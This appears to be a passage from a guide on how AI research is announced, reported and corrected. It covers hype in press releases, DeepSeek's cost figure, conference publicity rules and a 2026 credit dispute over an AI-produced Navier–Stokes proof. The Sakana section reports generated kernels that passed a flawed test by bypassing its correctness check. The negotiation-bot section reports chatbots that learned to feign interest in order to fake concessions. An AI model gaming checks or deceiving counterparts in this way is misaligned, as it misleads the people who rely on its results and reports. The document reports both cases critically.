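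These percentages are not rates for AI, because they come from a study of British universities and journals, where each release could be compared with a peer-reviewed paper. An AI company may publish a post with no paper, and it has a product to sell. People writing about AI are also more likely to exaggerate by turning a test score into a claim about a profession than by turning a correlation into a cause. The finding that news stories follow press releases probably does apply to AI, because technology reporters work under the same deadlines. The effect may be even stronger when the company's post is the only document available.

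### Finding someone independent

An independent expert is someone who didn't build, fund or sell the system and doesn't sell a rival. Reporters often don't consult one, without noticing the omission, because the people who built the system are easy to reach and know the most about it. One Canadian journalist told researchers that nobody was better placed to discuss AI than the people who make it.

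*News coverage of artificial intelligence reflects business and government hype* (Dandurand, McKelvey and Roberge, 2023), a study of Canadian newspapers between 2012 and 2021, reports that the deep-learning researcher Yoshua Bengio was mentioned nearly 500 times in 344 articles. The most frequently mentioned critic, the physicist Stephen Hawking, was mentioned 71 times. This is an example of the Matthew effect, since reporters call people whom other reporters have already quoted.

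Dandurand and colleagues object that such scientists want AI to succeed, because they have spent their careers on it and often also run companies or advise governments. The objection is fair, but a count of names doesn't show what the named people said. Bengio signed the open letter of March 2023 that called for a six-month pause in AI development. Dandurand and colleagues see the letter as another way of directing attention to the future, and think it drew coverage away from present harms.

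Studies of British and American news coverage also found a lean towards industry sources. The Reuters Institute's *UK media coverage of artificial intelligence dominated by industry, and industry sources* summarises a 2018 study of eight months of reporting in six outlets. A third of the articles relied on industry sources, nearly twice as many as relied on academics and six times as many as relied on government. Elon Musk appeared in 12% of the articles. Barakat (2024), in *Interrogating Mainstream Reporting on Artificial Intelligence*, found that 67% of the people quoted in a sample of *New York Times* articles from early 2024 worked in commercial technology. She also noticed that reporters called industry people "experts" but described a Berkeley professor as an "outside expert".

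The 33% and 67% figures don't establish a trend, because the first is a percentage of articles and the second is a percentage of people. The 2024 sample also covers only three months of one newspaper.

Vicsek, Feher and Nguyen (2026), in *Disappointment or hype?*, examined 208 articles published in the *New York Times*, *Washington Post* and *Wall Street Journal* between July 2021 and June 2022. Three quarters of the articles cited someone from a company, and eight articles cited an activist. They counted sources as invested if they had a stake in the product under discussion, including university researchers describing their own work. Of the articles that cited only invested sources, 71% stressed benefits over costs, compared with 46% of those that also cited others and 12% of those that cited no invested sources.

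The sources may not have caused the whole difference, because an article about a product launch is likely both to be positive and to quote the maker. Of the articles that cited only people with a stake, 21% still focused mainly on drawbacks, mostly because the journalists added their own criticism.

The right expert is often someone outside computer science. *How To Report Better on Artificial Intelligence*, a guide that the *Columbia Journalism Review* published in July 2023, gives the example of Social Sentinel, a company that said its software could use students' social-media posts to find those at risk of harming themselves. Experts told reporters at the *Dallas Morning News* that nobody can reliably predict suicidal thoughts from a single post. Economists and sociologists can help too, since the *New York Times* and *Wall Street Journal* discuss generative AI mostly in terms of its effects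 on society and the economy, according to *Framing Generative AI* (2026).

### Asking what was compared with what

The same guide, which the Pulitzer Center's *How To Report Better on Artificial Intelligence* (2023) reproduces, warns about figures like "95 percent accuracy". If five patients in a hundred have a disease, a program that calls everyone healthy is right 95% of the time but misses every sick patient. A reporter needs to ask how many sick people the system missed, how many healthy people it flagged, and whether the test cases resembled real ones. In 2016 the health-records company Epic released a tool for predicting sepsis, a dangerous reaction to infection. Hundreds of American hospitals used it before researchers at the University of Michigan tested it independently in 2021 and found that it worked much worse than advertised.

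The same question applies to costs. In January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek released R1, a model that works through problems in steps before answering. It performed close to the best American systems, and journalists reported that it had cost about $6 million, often comparing that with the hundreds of millions or billions of dollars that American companies were spending. On 27 January the chipmaker Nvidia lost almost $600 billion in market value.

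The figure came from a technical report DeepSeek had published the previous month on V3, the general model from which it later made R1. DeepSeek had trained V3 on 2,048 Nvidia H800 chips. It multiplied the number of hours of chip use, called GPU-hours, by an assumed rental price of $2 an hour for each chip.

| Stage of training V3 | GPU-hours | Cost at $2 an hour |
|---|---|---|
| Main training on text | 2,664,000 | $5,328,000 |
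| Learning to handle longer texts | 119,000 | $238,000 |
| Final training to follow instructions | 5,000 | $10,000 |
| Total | 2,788,000 | $5,576,000 |

The arithmetic is right, and the hours are plausible, since 2,048 chips running day and night would reach that total in about eight weeks. The report also said that the sum excluded earlier research and DeepSeek's experiments on designs and data. The sum left out salaries and the price of buying chips too. The $5.6 million is what someone who already knew how to train the model would have paid to rent computers for the final training run.

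Comparing DeepSeek's training cost with an American company's yearly spending therefore makes no sense. Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, gave a closer comparison that month when he wrote that his company had spent a few tens of millions of dollars on training Claude 3.5 Sonnet. As a rival, he had reason to play down DeepSeek's lead, but even by his figure DeepSeek had trained its model for much less.

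Some corrections to the reported cost of DeepSeek's model overstated it. The research firm SemiAnalysis estimated that the company's servers had cost about $1.6 billion, and people cited this as the "real" cost of the model. But DeepSeek could use those servers for years and for many models, so the estimate doesn't show what a single training run cost.

In September 2025 DeepSeek's researchers disclosed in *Nature* that turning V3 into R1 had taken about 147,000 GPU-hours, or $294,000 at the same $2 hourly rate. Some headlines then gave $294,000 as the cost of R1, leaving out V3. Adding V3's final run brings the total to about $5.9 million, so the original headline figure was roughly right for the computing in both final runs. A fair sentence would have been: "DeepSeek says the final training runs used computing time worth about $6 million at rental prices, not counting research, staff or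 equipment."

### Writing the headline last

A reporter who starts with a headline tends to collect facts that fit it. Even a careful reporter may have no control over the published headline because, as Adams and colleagues note, a sub-editor normally writes it. The reporter can send the sub-editor a suggested headline and a note on claims the story doesn't support.

In 2017 researchers at Facebook and Georgia Tech published *Deal or No Deal?*, a paper on teaching programs to negotiate. Two chatbots had to divide some books, hats and balls. Each was given its own point values for the items, but not the other's. The researchers first trained a network to imitate 5,808 negotiations between people. Then two copies bargained with each other, and the training program rewarded a copy for the points it won.

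The copies had started with human phrasing, but the reward did not require them to keep writing English. When both were learning at once, each could adapt to the other's odd habits. Their messages turned into strings of repeated words. Dhruv Batra, one of the researchers, told the magazine *Fast Company* in July that there had been "no reward to sticking to English language". He suggested that saying a word five times might come to mean wanting five of an item.

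The researchers wanted chatbots that could negotiate with people, so they changed the training. They let only one copy of the model learn and froze the other after it had been trained to imitate people, so the learner had to stay intelligible to a partner that still used human phrasing. They also mixed in more training on the human negotiations. The paper they published in June described all of this.

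In late July, news sites and newspapers in several countries reported that Facebook had shut down the chatbots because they had invented a language. Some said its engineers had panicked. Batra called the coverage "clickbaity and irresponsible" and explained that changing the settings of an experiment isn't the same as shutting down an AI.

Facebook exaggerated the result in its own blog post, writing that the bots "developed their own language for negotiating", when the paper described a divergence from human language. The press added the panic, though reporters could have read in the June paper that the researchers had described the problem and the remedy six weeks before the alleged emergency. The paper also had a better story about chatbots that learned to feign interest in an item that was worthless to them, so that they could give it up later as if making a concession.

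### Eighteen pitfalls

The best-known list of such errors is *A checklist of eighteen pitfalls in AI journalism* (Kapoor and Narayanan, 2022). It draws on more than 50 articles from the *New York Times*, CNN, the *Financial Times*, TechCrunch and VentureBeat, and sorts the pitfalls into four groups.

The first group covers misleading comparisons between AI and people, such as a photograph of a robot above a story about software that searches financial data. The second covers exaggerated or false claims, including unsupported predictions and misreadings of academic studies. The third concerns sources and includes repeating a company's own phrases. The last covers neglect of limitations, such as giving an accuracy figure without explaining it or leaving a critic's objections until the end.

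*Eighteen pitfalls to beware of in AI journalism*, the blog post that introduced the checklist, links to annotated articles. The two computer scientists found 19 problems in one of them, a 1,500-word *New York Times* feature from December 2019. The feature described Bakpax, a product for marking homework, and relied almost entirely on company spokespeople.

Two of the problems are factual errors. The article said that the software "teaches itself how to score", but the software only compared students' answers with the correct ones that people had entered. The article also said studies had shown that machine-learning systems could raise students' performance more than human tutors did, but the study it cited never mentioned machine learning.

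The article also had problems with sourcing and credit. Its phrases about reading handwriting and "auto-grading" matched those on the company's website. It said that online courses had freed teachers from lecturing, but didn't mention the people who record the lectures and maintain the courses. It mentioned privacy only briefly, with a reassurance from the developer.

The remaining complaints are more about tone. One is that the article credited a "machine-learning revolution" with the first real progress in the field. Bakpax closed in May 2022, which the blog post calls "hardly a surprise". But start-ups with good products close too, so the closure is weak evidence of how well the software marked homework. An editor using the checklist should fix the two false statements before the adjectives, though the list gives all eighteen pitfalls equal weight.

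A second annotated article shows how a headline can leave out a study's main message. In September 2019 CNN announced that AI might be as good as medical specialists at diagnosing disease. The review it covered found that fewer than 1% of papers on diagnostic AI followed robust reporting practices. Near the end of the article, CNN quoted an expert who said the real story was that "the general standard of evaluating performance of AI is shoddy".

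### Guidelines for reporters and researchers

Several organisations published advice on covering AI after ChatGPT made it a common news subject. In August 2023 the Associated Press added a chapter on AI to its Stylebook, the manual that many American newsrooms follow. Garance Burke, who led the work, told the Reuters Institute in *Focus on the humans, not the robots* (2023) that reporters should ask how a system works, where people use it, how well it performs, who profits and whom it might harm. She warned them about developers who call their tools revolutionary, and against writing stories that give software feelings or intentions.

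The *Columbia Journalism Review* guide is more technical than the AP's advice and includes questions about training data, test cases and the choice of measure. It is more useful for checking a single result, but harder to use for reporters without training in statistics. UNESCO's *Reporting on artificial intelligence*, a handbook of the same year, is for people who teach journalism. It can prepare students to ask such questions, but it won't help a reporter with a story due that day.

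All three address journalists, although the health studies suggest that many of the problems start with researchers and press officers. Wilson (2025), in *NLP Meets the World*, advises researchers who work on language and speak to reporters. He asks them to explain what they mean by words such as "reason" and "predict", and to describe the test behind a claim. He also advises them to accept a reporter's harmless metaphor, then explain where it misleads. Finally, he suggests mentioning older successes, such as spam filters and searchable scans of old books, as a reminder that useful research takes time to mature.

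Researchers can use this advice now, and it fits the evidence that careful wording in a press release can survive into the news. But Wilson did not test whether the advice changes any stories, and the other guidelines report no such test. The trial of cautious press releases still comes closest to one.

### Can a checklist make reporters too sceptical?

One objection to anti-hype advice is that it covers only overstatement. A reporter who learns to spot eighteen kinds of overstatement, and no kind of understatement, may come to assume that a skeptical story is an accurate one.

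The checklist itself contains an example. Under unjustified claims about progress, Kapoor and Narayanan quoted a 2021 *New York Times* article that called chatbots clumsy but said that "they will eventually become truly conversational". They objected, reasonably, that the newspaper gave no evidence. But they published the list on 30 September 2022, and a reader who concluded that the forecast was probably wrong would have been badly prepared for the release of ChatGPT two months later.

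Newspapers were already lowering expectations by then. Vicsek and colleagues found more language of disappointment than of hype in the three American papers' coverage from the year ending in June 2022, although most articles contained neither. One *Wall Street Journal* article reported researchers saying it was time to "reset expectations". Some of the disappointment was deserved, as with IBM's Watson, which had fallen far short of the company's promises, but the lowered expectations proved wrong over the next few years.

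More recent coverage may also lean towards caution. *The Many Morals of AI* (2026) reports a "cautionary bias" in North American stories about AI compared with those from elsewhere. A language model labelled each story's view of AI as positive, negative or neutral, but these labels can't show whether a negative story was accurate. Nobody has measured whether checklists make reporters more negative.

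Most of the checklist's eighteen items ask for evidence, which is not the same as disbelieving, but a few make claims about the technology that are now dated. The warning against comparing AI with human skills says that AI tools work only in a narrow range of settings. The *Columbia Journalism Review* guide quotes the linguist Emily Bender as saying that nobody can test a company's claim to have built an "everything machine". Nobody can test every use, but researchers now test general-purpose models across many subjects. The law professors who preferred an AI's answers to their colleagues' were comparing it with human skill under fair conditions.

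The simplest fix is to demand the same evidence for claims about what AI can't do as for claims about what it can. Wilson gives the example of researchers who argued in 2025 that some models cannot think because their accuracy collapsed on complex tasks. He points out that people also fail when a task becomes complex enough, and nobody concludes that they can't think.

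## Announcing a result on company blogs and social media, and correcting it

A laboratory can also announce a result on its own site and social-media accounts, without a reporter and whenever it chooses. Suppose the hospital group in the hypothetical X-ray study submits its paper in November to a conference that will decide at the end of February. The group can post the preprint immediately or wait. The press officer can publish a post with the preprint, after the decision, or without a paper. The researchers can announce the work themselves, leave it to the hospital, or hope that someone with a large following shares it.

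Posting in November gives the group a public date for its result three months earlier, and a doctoral student on the team can show the paper to employers. Mistakes also surface sooner, as they did with the claim of a perfect MIT score.

The argument for waiting is that the numbers may change, as the hospital group's reported lead did in review. How soon to announce a result is a separate choice from how much to release with it. A company that announces quickly but releases no paper, code or test data gets attention without giving outsiders anything to check.

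### Claiming territory

In June 2017 Yoav Goldberg, a language researcher at Bar-Ilan University in Israel, published *An Adversarial Review of "Adversarial Generation of Natural Language"*, an angry essay about a preprint from Montreal. The preprint described a way to generate text by training one network to produce sentences and another to tell them from real ones. Goldberg objected to the phrase "natural language" in the title because the sample sentences were short and often ungrammatical.

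He also complained about "flag planting", or posting a hasty paper to claim a topic. Later researchers have to cite the first paper, however weak it is. A group that spends a year doing the job properly may then hear from reviewers that the idea isn't new. Famous laboratories gain the most because readers trust their names.

Yann LeCun, who then ran Facebook's AI research, replied on Facebook. He argued that posting papers quickly had sped up the whole field, that a dated preprint shows who had an idea first, and that other researchers soon sort the good ideas from the bad. He also read the essay as a field's attempt to defend itself against newcomers who used deep learning. Goldberg answered that he objected to claims that the results didn't support, and that he used deep learning himself and had nothing against preprints.

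LeCun was right that a preprint is good evidence of priority, but its date can't show that the method works. Flag planting succeeds because readers credit the first paper with both priority and a working method. Goldberg's case is weaker if it blames preprints alone. Ehud Reiter, who studies text generation at the University of Aberdeen, wrote in *Response to Goldberg’s Blog on Deep Learning for NLG* (Reiter, 2017) that he also saw major problems in peer-reviewed papers at top venues.

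Conferences have since reduced the advantage of announcing a result first. ICML, a leading machine-learning conference, states in its 2026 *Peer-review Ethics* that authors need not discuss work that became public less than two months before the deadline. The Association for Computational Linguistics (ACL) set a three-month limit for detailed comparisons in its *Submission, Review and Citation Policy*, though authors should still cite recent work where they can. CVPR, the main computer-vision conference, tells its 2026 reviewers not to reject a paper solely because a similar idea has appeared on arXiv. These rules help a group that had nearly finished when a rival's preprint came out, but at ICML a group that needs another year still has to explain what its work adds.

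### What a share is worth

Promotion may bring credit as well as attention. Weissburg, Arora and colleagues (2024), in *Position*, studied two people on X, AK and Aran Komatsuzaki, who post other researchers' new preprints to large audiences. Half of the papers the two accounts shared had been on arXiv for less than a day.

The researchers paired each shared paper with one that neither AK nor Komatsuzaki had shared. Both papers had to come from the same venue and year, and fall into the same bands for the number of authors and for the citation records of the first and most prominent authors. A program then compared embeddings of the titles and abstracts and chose the pairs whose subjects matched best overall.

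| | AK | Komatsuzaki |
|---|---|---|
| Pairs of papers | 6,890 | 955 |
| Median citations, shared paper | 24 | 31 |
| Median citations, similar paper | 14 | 12 |
| Ratio | 1.7 | 2.6 |

The abstract gives the gap as "2-3 times", which is generous for AK, who supplied most of the pairs.

Matching approximates an experiment only if the paired papers don't differ in anything else that affects citations. AK and Komatsuzaki choose what to share, and they may be good at spotting papers that would have done well anyway. To test this, Weissburg and colleagues compared conference reviewers' scores for the 939 pairs where they could find them. The scores of the shared papers and the others did not differ significantly.

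Before adjustment, a shared paper was 19 percentage points more likely than its partner to be in the more-cited half. They also subtracted the gap in review scores from the gap in citations, which reduced the advantage but did not eliminate it. This adjustment assumes that other factors that increase citations raise review scores equally, which may not be true. The matching did not account for the authors' employer or whether they had released code. A paper from a big company with a free model to download could be more likely both to be shared by AK and to be cited.

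Weissburg and colleagues cite randomised trials in other fields that found no significant effect of tweets on citations, but point out that machine-learning researchers use X more and that the two accounts they studied have far more followers than those in earlier studies. These differences may matter, and AK could test whether they do by choosing at random which of the papers he was about to share he actually posts. Until somebody runs such a test, the best guess is that a share helps a paper, but by less than the table suggests. Even a proven effect wouldn't show that the extra citations would otherwise have gone to a rival who deserved them.

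### Publicity during anonymous review

Most leading AI conferences hide authors' names from reviewers so that they judge papers from famous and unknown laboratories the same way. A popular post about a paper can undermine this by revealing who wrote it.

CVPR's attendees vote on its rules at meetings of a committee called PAMI-TC. In 2015 they forbade authors to discuss a submitted paper with the media before acceptance, according to PAMI-TC's *List of Approved TC Motions*. By 2021 laboratories were running social media campaigns instead. A new *Motion* proposed to ban promotion on social media during review. It argued that the excitement might lead reviewers to assume a paper was good, and that the campaigns put groups with few followers at a disadvantage. It still allowed preprints, because experts read arXiv and can judge the work there, and it argued that scientific progress comes from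 experts, not the general public.

CVPR applied the ban more strictly than the motion required. Its *Reviewer Guidelines* (2021) started the ban four weeks before the submission deadline, so authors could not promote their papers from 19 October 2021 to 2 March 2022 without risking rejection.

In 2023, 22 researchers asked for the repeal of CVPR's ban on authors publicizing their submissions on social media. According to PAMI-TC's meeting notes, they argued that colleagues at the same institution and outsiders with large followings, such as AK, could still promote the papers. Well-known authors therefore got publicity while others got none, so in the researchers' view the rule burdened the people it was supposed to help. Attendees voted for repeal by 626 to 418, according to *CVPR 2023 Voting Results* (2023), published by CVF, which co-sponsors the conference.

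The ACL went further than CVPR and restricted the preprints themselves. From 2018, authors could not post or update a preprint under their own names from one month before the deadline until the decision. They could post earlier, but then had to declare the preprint and stop publicising it. The ban on updates was meant to stop people from claiming credit for an idea with a placeholder and filling it in later.

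The rule protected anonymity, but it somewhat disadvantaged researchers who had to find a job during the embargo or who saw similar work appear online before they could post their own. In September 2023, ACL's *Survey on Anonymity Period Policy* (2023), which lists Goldberg among the contacts, asked members about dropping the rule. The ACL adopted the change on 12 January 2024, effective from the 15 February deadline.

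The Association for Computational Linguistics (ACL) now lets authors post and discuss their work at any time. ACL Rolling Review, which handles submissions to its conferences, looks first for reviewers who don't know who wrote a paper, and warns that wide publicity makes them harder to find. The conferences also planned awards for unpublicised work. In its author guidelines, the ACL still cautions against extensive advertising.

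Two years later, Pranav, Storks and Lauscher (2026), in *The Double Bind*, looked at who had used the new freedom. In 2019, about 8% of papers were online before review, both from the 50 institutions that publish the most and from those ranked below 250th. By 2025, the share was 52% for the top 50 and 36% for those below 250th. One of the students they interviewed pointed out that a well-resourced group could always get round the old rule by finishing a month early.

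Pranav and colleagues also analysed 1,923 reviews. Papers from the top 50 institutions scored 3.47 out of 5 when reviewers knew the authors and 3.21 when they didn't. Papers from elsewhere got no significant benefit. They conclude that the anonymity period had not protected underrepresented researchers, and they recommend better reviewing and funding for inclusion instead.

The reviews don't really support that conclusion. They date from late 2023 to mid-2025, so they don't cover most of the years when the rule applied. An advantage for recognised authors at top institutions looks like a reason to hide names. The sample also contains only accepted papers, and reviewers may recognise the people who do the best work. The 75 researchers who answered a survey and the 14 who gave interviews provide better evidence against the rule. Nearly half of those surveyed thought that preprinting made no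 difference to whether their own papers were accepted.

CVPR still has a press embargo in 2026, and the penalty for breaking it is removal from the conference. If the hospital group submits there, it can put the paper on arXiv, build a website for it and post about it on X, as long as nobody mentions the submission. The press officer may describe the technology to a reporter but not the submitted paper, a distinction most reporters would have trouble seeing.

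### Sakana's faster GPU code

In February 2025 the Tokyo company Sakana AI announced the AI CUDA Engineer, which used language models to translate operations from PyTorch, a standard deep-learning library, into CUDA kernels. CUDA is Nvidia's system for programming its graphics chips, or GPUs, and a kernel is a small program that performs one operation on them, such as multiplying two matrices. A test program checked and timed each kernel, and the AI CUDA Engineer built on the fastest ones.

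In issue 401 of his newsletter *Import AI*, Clark (2025) quotes Sakana's claim of kernels "as high as 10—100x faster" than PyTorch's. That range described the best cases. By Sakana's own figures, the system improved 186 of 250 test tasks, and the median speedup on those was 1.52 times.

Many of the best results were not real. Sakana later explained that a flaw in how its test program handled memory had, in a number of cases, let kernels bypass the check for correct answers. A kernel that skips the calculation can be arbitrarily fast. The search made the problem worse, because a system that tries many kernels and keeps the fastest tends to keep the faulty ones, even if they are rare.

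Sakana had published its best kernels, so outsiders could run them. Within about a day, users on X, including main_horse, were reporting problems. Kowatek's *Sakana walks back claims that its AI can dramatically speed up model*, a repost of TechCrunch's story, reports that one user measured a threefold slowdown. Lucas Beyer of OpenAI wrote that the original code had a subtle error. He had pasted one kernel, supposedly 150 times faster, into OpenAI's o3-mini, which found the error in 11 seconds. Beyer added two points, either of which might have stopped the announcement: such simple code had no chance of beating Nvidia's optimised routines, and Sakana had timed its kernels twice with wildly different results.

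The threefold slowdown applies to only one kernel, so TechCrunch overstated the problem when it wrote that the system "didn't work". Clark's view that some of the results were impressive and some bogus fits the evidence better.

Sakana admitted the problem almost at once. In a statement printed by the technology site Hackster in *Sakana AI Claims Its "AI CUDA Engineer" Can Deliver 10-100× Performance Gains*, the company said it had tightened the test and was revising the paper and its results. It apologised for "our oversight" and thanked main_horse by name. It also said the system could find "other novel exploits", which makes a badly written test sound a little like evidence of the product's ability.

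That September, Robert Lange and colleagues at Sakana published *Towards Robust Agentic CUDA Kernel Benchmarking, Verification, and Optimization*. They argued that existing tests for machine-written kernels had loopholes and offered a stricter set, shifting the emphasis from speed to checking. This was a better response than most companies manage, and it was possible because Sakana had released the original kernels. Outsiders could not have refuted the claim from a blog post alone.

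### How far a correction travels

Corrections seem to reach far fewer people than the claims they correct. The figure people quote, 75 to 1, comes from a 2019 essay by Gary Marcus, the critic in the Rubik's Cube argument. JPT's *An Epidemic of AI Misinformation* reprints the relevant part.

*The Economist* published an interview with GPT-2, an early OpenAI language model, and described the answers as unedited, although a journalist had picked each one from five candidates, favouring coherence and humour. On Twitter, the economist Erik Brynjolfsson called the interview impressive and later posted a correction. By Marcus's count, people retweeted the first post about 75 times as often as the correction.

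The 75 to 1 ratio compares two posts by one man. Marcus then turned to an *MIT Technology Review* story about a neural network that solved a physics problem "100 million times faster" than usual. He and Ernest Davis had written a rebuttal pointing out that the network only approximated a simplified version of the problem. Marcus wrote that he wouldn't be surprised if the original had spread at least 75 times as widely as their rebuttal, but he was guessing after a glance at retweets.

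Retweets are also a poor measure of readership. People have less reason to share a correction than an exciting claim, though they may read the correction and change their minds. When a newspaper amends its own story, as *The Washington Post* did with its Rubik's Cube article, the correction reaches later readers without any retweets. The direction of Marcus's figure is plausible, but the number is not reliable as a general rate.

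### Writing the correction

A correction should appear where the claim did, but Hinton's corrections about backpropagation appeared elsewhere. On X, the author can repost the original post with the correction attached, so that people who shared it can share the correction too.

A correction should also be as easy to see as the original claim. Hackster, for example, put Sakana's statement above its old story. If a company announced a claim in a headline, the correction needs its own headline, and if the claim stayed pinned to the top of an account for a week, the correction should too. Conference errata don't meet this standard. CVPR agreed in 2015 to publish them, but in a separate section of the proceedings, and they are not presented at the conference.

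An incorrect announcement should stay visible, clearly marked as wrong. When Kevin Weil deleted his post about the Erdős problems, people who had repeated the claim lost the easiest way to see what was wrong with it. arXiv keeps every version of a preprint, so readers can compare an old table with the new one. Removing an announcement makes sense when the error could hurt someone, such as a wrong dose, but even then a note can describe what was removed.

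A correction should give the old claim, the new one, what still holds and who found the mistake. For the hospital group's post, it might read: "Corrected 2 March. We wrote in November that our network beat an older method by three points. A reviewer suggested a stronger method, and our lead over that one is one and a half points. The 93% accuracy figure has not changed." The press officer can then send the same text to every reporter who covered the story.

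## Giving credit for results that an AI system produced

Historians can trace credit for backpropagation by comparing dated papers, but credit is harder to trace when a company's own AI system produces a result. The company chooses the problem, pays for the computing and writes the announcement. Its system was trained on much of what researchers have published, and may also have been trained on drafts that customers typed into the company's products. Nobody may be able to tell which of these texts an idea came from.

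In August 2026, after OpenAI announced ten results from its model Astra, Stephen Miller of Yeshiva University said that the result on packing spheres relied on his 2016 paper. eChai Ventures' *The Navier-Stokes Week* (2026), a collection of posts and press reports, quotes his complaint that the company was "running roughshod over the work of others". OpenAI promised updates in line with academic practice.

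Anyone can compare Miller's paper with OpenAI's, but outsiders can't check the complaint that Andreas Thom, a mathematician at TU Dresden, made about another of the ten results. That result was the first non-sofic group, a system of symmetries that finite systems can't closely approximate. Thom and a colleague had spent months working on related problems with ChatGPT. According to Notebookcheck's *Plainly dishonest* (2026), he asked two OpenAI researchers whether those conversations had entered the training data and whether the system could look them up. Mark Sellke replied in one line that this had not happened.

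Thom now calls the reply dishonest because he thinks it addressed only whether the conversations had been looked up. He was also surprised that Astra had taken the route he had worked on, when most researchers favoured another. That is a reason to ask, but not evidence of copying, and Thom doesn't claim to have proof. He wants OpenAI to explain the basis for its denial.

### What OpenAI's system proved

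A larger dispute followed five weeks later. OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026), published on 8 September, announced a solution to one of the seven problems for which the Clay Mathematics Institute offers $1 million each. The solution was new, unlike the Erdős solutions that GPT-5 had found in old papers.

The Navier–Stokes equations apply Newton's second law, that force equals mass times acceleration, to a fluid:

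∂u/∂t + (u·∇)u = −∇p + ν∇²u + f

The left side is the acceleration of the fluid, whose velocity is u. The right side is the sum of the push from differences in pressure p, the friction within the fluid, whose strength is the viscosity ν, and any outside force f, such as gravity or a propeller. Mathematicians wanted to know whether a flow that starts smooth must stay smooth, or whether its speed can become infinite somewhere in a finite time, which they call a singularity or blowup. Real fluids are made of molecules and can't do this, so the equations stop describing the world where a blowup occurs.

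The official problem consists of four statements, and proving any one of them is enough. Under statements A and B, a flow with no outside force always stays smooth, either in infinite space or in a space that repeats in every direction. Under statements C and D, some smooth starting flow and some smooth force lead to a breakdown in those same two settings. OpenAI's system proved C and D. In its solution, the fluid starts at rest and a smooth force acts on it. A swirl then shrinks, stretches into a thin strand and speeds up without limit, while the total energy stays finite.

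Keeping the force smooth is the hard part. It is easy to write down a flow that blows up, put it into the equation and calculate the force f that would produce it, but that force usually becomes infinite too. In OpenAI's solution, the terms for acceleration, pressure and friction become enormous near the singularity, but they cancel so precisely that the remaining force is smooth.

GPT-6 Astra, a model OpenAI had already released, then rewrote the proof in Lean, a programming language in which a computer checks every step. Quanta Magazine's *AI Has Solved One of Math's $1 Million Millennium Prize Problems* explains that people still have to confirm that the Lean statement is the one mathematicians meant. The check shows that the proof is correct, but not where its ideas came from.

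Write-ups can easily overstate the result by leaving out the external force. According to *OpenAI says AI solved a $1 million math problem*, in the newsletter Popular AI (2026), many readers think the problem is whether a fluid can blow up by itself. The proof leaves that question open for the Navier–Stokes equations, but it still meets the official terms, which allow a force in statements C and D.

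### Where the strategy came from

Most specialists left f out of the equations because they assumed it made no difference to whether a flow blows up. Luis Martínez-Zoroa and his doctoral adviser, Diego Córdoba, thought it might matter. Beginning with Martínez-Zoroa's 2021 dissertation, they worked out a way to build a blowup from infinitely many layers, each a well-behaved solution, in what Martínez-Zoroa calls an "infinite cascade".

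The total force in their construction was not smooth, even though each layer's force was. For example, suppose we add up waves, each half as tall as the one before and with twice as many ripples. Every wave is smooth and the heights add up to a finite total, but the waves are all equally steep at the point where they start, so their slopes there add up to infinity. By 2023 Córdoba and Martínez-Zoroa had proved a blowup with a rough force for a version of the Euler equations, which describe a fluid without friction.

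Tristan Buckmaster, a professor at New York University, and Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, began this work about a year before the dispute. Buckmaster says their collaboration was private and involved neither employer. They used Anthropic's Claude and OpenAI's coding tool Codex. On 15 August 2026 they obtained a blowup of the Euler equations with a smooth force, and a week later they had checked it in Lean. Buckmaster called a language model's first version of the proof "the most horrendous I have ever read".

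In the statement he published with the results, Buckmaster credited the basic idea to Córdoba and Martínez-Zoroa and wrote that Martínez-Zoroa deserved a Fields Medal. Charles Fefferman, who wrote the official description of the prize problem, told Quanta Magazine that Córdoba and Martínez-Zoroa were the heroes of the story.

### The first week of September

| Date | Buckmaster and Alpöge | OpenAI |
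|---|---|---|
| 28 August | Working on a readable version of their proof | Starts training a new internal model |
| 1 September | | Hears a rumour and launches its agents |
| 3 September | Buckmaster writes to a mathematician at OpenAI | |
| 5 September | | The agents reach a proof |
| 6 September | Buckmaster speaks to OpenAI twice | Finishes the Lean check |
| 7 September | Publish three results just before midnight | |
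| 8 September | | Publishes its own proof |

OpenAI began its effort after hearing a rumour that someone had solved two Millennium Prize problems. Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, said his team had heard that Anthropic's models had solved one and was curious whether its own could do the same. Elliot Glazer, who runs the mathematics work at the research group Epoch AI, tried to trace the story. Every version he found came from someone at OpenAI, and the number and names of the problems changed between versions. A public prediction that Claude had solved Navier–Stokes drew 3.4 million views, according to eChai Ventures. Buckmaster and Alpöge had solved neither of the problems named in the rumour, so an exaggerated story about their result led a rival to spend millions of dollars.

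OpenAI says its staff gave the new model all the open Millennium problems and set separate groups of agents on the four Navier–Stokes statements. They also tried easier problems, and nearly 100 agents spent about 50 hours proving that the Euler equations can blow up with no outside force. The staff then moved agents from other problems to Navier–Stokes and gave them the Euler proof. They used Codex to pass the best ideas between groups, and switched to a further-trained version of the model when one was ready. The group that succeeded had about 10,000 agents and finished roughly 88 hours after the first agents started. The Lean version took another 17 hours.

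OpenAI's Sébastien Bubeck had told Alpöge in a message that the model needed "very little human input". Buckmaster says this was untrue, because he learned during the calls that a whole team had been steering the model. Bubeck has since said that nobody on the team had research-level knowledge of fluid dynamics. The phrase is therefore fair if it refers to mathematical ideas, but misleading about the choice of problems and the exchange of results between groups, which OpenAI's own post describes.

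Buckmaster was suspicious because the proof used an outside force. He and Alpöge had quietly chosen that approach, and he knew of almost nobody else working on it. He argued that a model given only the problem statement would not arrive at it in a few days. But the choice can be explained without a leak. Two of the four official statements include a force, and OpenAI says its staff tried all four. The agents could also read a stored copy of the internet, and Córdoba and Martínez-Zoroa had published their papers.

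The rumour at least determined when OpenAI began its work. Kevin Bryan, an economist at the University of Toronto, wrote on X that OpenAI had followed a path "partly based on rumors of a strategy that might work". If he is right, the company also learned something about the method from the rumour, though its own account doesn't mention this.

OpenAI's accounts of how the two proofs compare don't quite match. Its post said they "differ significantly", and Altman wrote that the approaches appeared different. But according to Scientific American's *OpenAI claims blockbuster math breakthrough amid swirl of controversy*, Bubeck said at a press briefing the same day that the Navier–Stokes proof followed a similar method to the pair's, though he denied that their work had influenced it. He stressed a difference in the Euler results, which OpenAI's system had reached by other means and without a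 force.

When Alpöge began reading OpenAI's paper, he wrote that it looked closer to another Euler proof that he and Buckmaster had found. This resemblance would be the most awkward for OpenAI if it held up, but he was giving a first impression in a joking post.

### The offers of authorship

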